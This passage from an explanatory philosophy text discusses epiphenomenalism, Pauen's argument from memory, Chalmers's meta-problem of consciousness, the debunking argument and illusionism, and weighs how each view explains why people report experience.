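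Another reply starts from how children learn words for sensations. A child touches something hot, the heat causes activity in the child's brain, and an adult says "hot". The child's brain connects the two, and afterwards the same kind of activity produces the word. If epiphenomenalism is true, that activity also causes the sensation. So under normal conditions, a person who reports feeling something hot is correct, because they have the kind of sensation that hot objects usually cause in them.

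The account does guarantee that such reports are correct, but only in a weak sense. If hot things had always given the child the sensation that cold things give other people, the child would still have learned to say "hot", and the report would still be correct by this standard. The account explains how words can match sensations that have no effects, but not how anyone knows that those sensations exist.

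### Pauen's argument from memory

Robinson's reply and the reply about words both assume that laws connect brain activity with experience. In 2006, the philosopher Michael Pauen asked how epiphenomenalists could know that such laws exist. They think these laws are independent of the laws of physics, so they must accept that a world could have the same physics without them. Pauen challenged them to give evidence that our world is not like that.

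He was willing to grant that people know what they are feeling now. But to establish a law linking brain activity to pain, the cook would have to remember many burns and the pains that went with them, and those memories are stored in the brain. If epiphenomenalism is true, the memories would be the same even if the earlier burns had not hurt, or had felt different. So they are no evidence that the brain activity and the pain have regularly gone together.

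Alexander Staudacher answered that this demands too much. People know that there are tables and chairs, though nobody can prove that they are not a brain in a vat receiving false signals from a computer. Physicists don't have to refute the vat story before doing physics, and perhaps epiphenomenalists needn't rule out a world without the laws either. Staudacher added that one can raise similar doubts against interactionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests one against physicalism. Pain might be identical with a combination of brain activity and a phase of the moon, while memory depends on the brain activity alone. Nobody could then tell from memory that some past injuries had not hurt.

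Staudacher is right that no view can answer every sceptic, but the comparison with the vat is not quite fair. People usually think that they remember a table partly because there was a table, and in the vat story they have to imagine that this is false. Epiphenomenalists believe, as part of their own theory, that no memory of pain exists because of the pain. Pauen's argument doesn't refute this, but it shows that they have to take the laws on trust, although the case for their view was supposed to rest on respect for physical evidence.

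### Explaining why people think consciousness is a problem

If every movement has a sufficient neural cause, there must be a neural explanation of why people say they are conscious, and of why philosophers write books about how puzzling consciousness is. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers calls the problem of finding this explanation the meta-problem. It is the problem of why people think there is a "hard problem", his name for the question of why brain processes give rise to experience at all. A solution would explain in physical or computational terms why people say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical", rather than just saying they have noticed that consciousness isn't physical.

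Because the meta-problem concerns behaviour, scientists can study it as they study memory or speech. Ordinary people seem to share some of the philosophers' puzzlement. In one experiment that Chalmers cites, they judged that things tied to subjective experience were relatively hard for science to explain. But not everyone feels the puzzle, so a complete explanation would also have to cover the people who don't.

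Chalmers thinks the most promising answer lies in how the brain represents the world and itself. When the cook is burned, the brain represents hurting as a simple quality of the palm, rather than representing nerve fibres as firing at a certain rate. The brain also keeps a simplified model of its own states, which represents the cook as directly aware of that quality. The model leaves out the mechanism because the cook doesn't need it. Nothing in the model connects the pain with the activity of neurons, so if someone tells the cook that they are the same thing, the claim sounds incredible. Dennett made a similar comparison with a computer screen, where a folder icon is a convenient way to handle files though there is no folder inside the machine.

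Other theorists have built a simple program along these lines. It uses a theorem prover, which is software that draws logical conclusions from given statements, and some of its reports resemble what people say about consciousness. Most people would deny that a program this simple is conscious, so such reports are weak evidence of experience. In people, the explanation is still a sketch, and Chalmers himself says it describes what needs explaining more than it provides an explanation.

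### The debunking argument

Illusionists expect a solution to the meta-problem to undermine the belief in experience. Chalmers, who doesn't share their view, states the argument for them:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Philosophers make the same kind of argument about gods and morality. If psychologists could explain why people believe in gods without assuming that gods exist, the belief could be true only by luck.

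Whether the argument works depends on what "independent" means. A physicist could explain the cook's belief that there is a table in the kitchen by describing particles, light and nerve cells, without using the word "table". The belief would still be justified, because those particles make up the table and the table caused the belief. Likewise, if the pain is part of the brain activity that produces the words "that hurt", as identity theorists think, then the pain helped to cause those words, and the argument fails.

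Epiphenomenalists can't say this, but they can appeal to acquaintance, which doesn't depend on causes. Chalmers thinks this answers the debunking argument but leaves an awkward coincidence. Even if the cook's belief contains the pain, the cook's inclination to say "that hurt" comes from processes that could have occurred without the pain. It then seems lucky that people who talk about pain feel pain, rather than pleasure or nothing.

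The match between experience and what people say about it is the same kind of coincidence as James's match between experience and useful behaviour. An epiphenomenalist may be able to explain both with one law. If a law connects pain with the brain activity that causes avoidance, and children learn the word "hurt" for that same activity, burns will hurt and people will say so truthfully. Leaving one law unexplained is better than leaving two, but this gives no reason to believe that the law exists.

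### What the meta-problem costs each view

Identity theorists avoid the coincidence, but they have to concede to the illusionists that many people are wrong to be convinced that their pain could not be brain activity. Some fact about how people think must then explain the mistake. Chalmers regards this as a mild form of illusionism and says that it does not solve the hard problem, because one can still ask why that activity hurts.

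Chalmers prefers the view that experience "realises" the processes behind our reports, meaning that it does the causal work in them. Interactionists and Russellian monists can both say this. If so, it is no accident that people who say they are in pain are in pain. But the structure of the processes seems to explain the reports regardless of what does the causal work. If something unfelt could have filled the same structure, it is still a little lucky that experience does. Mørch's view would remove the luck, because only a feeling that hurts could play pain's causal role.

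Theories that tie consciousness to a particular brain process can also be judged by whether that process helps explain why people say they are conscious. The workspace theory does fairly well, because people can report only what the brain has broadcast, though this doesn't explain why they find consciousness mysterious. Integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts work together as a unified whole, does worse. According to the theory, a computer could simulate a conscious system and make all the same reports without being conscious, so integration doesn't seem to be what produces the reports.

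Illusionists can explain people's reports of experience without appealing to luck, but their view faces another objection. Chalmers argues that they can't dissolve the hard problem by denying only that experience is private or non-physical, since the problem arises as soon as one admits that people feel anything. He concludes that they have to deny that anyone feels pain in the sense that seems obvious to everyone. He argues that illusionism is false because people sometimes feel pain and, if illusionism were true, nobody would.

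An illusionist will answer that the theory predicts this reaction, since a brain with the right sort of model would find it obvious that it felt pain whether or not it did. Chalmers accepts the prediction but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds it obvious. Neither side can persuade the other with these arguments, but illusionists must also explain why people readily accept that a stick in water isn't really bent, yet find it almost impossible to believe that their pain is an illusion. Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, calls the problem of explaining this resistance the illusion meta-problem.

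Chalmers hopes that solving the meta-problem will shed light on the hard problem. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts it, because each of the main views can explain in its own way why people find consciousness puzzling, and there is no way to tell which explanation is correct. That may be too pessimistic about theories that tie consciousness to a particular brain process. If neuroscientists found the circuits that make people say "that hurt", and the process a theory identifies with consciousness played no part in them, the theory would be hard to defend. But White's doubt is justified for the dispute between epiphenomenalists and identity theorists, because both would expect neuroscientists to find the same circuits.
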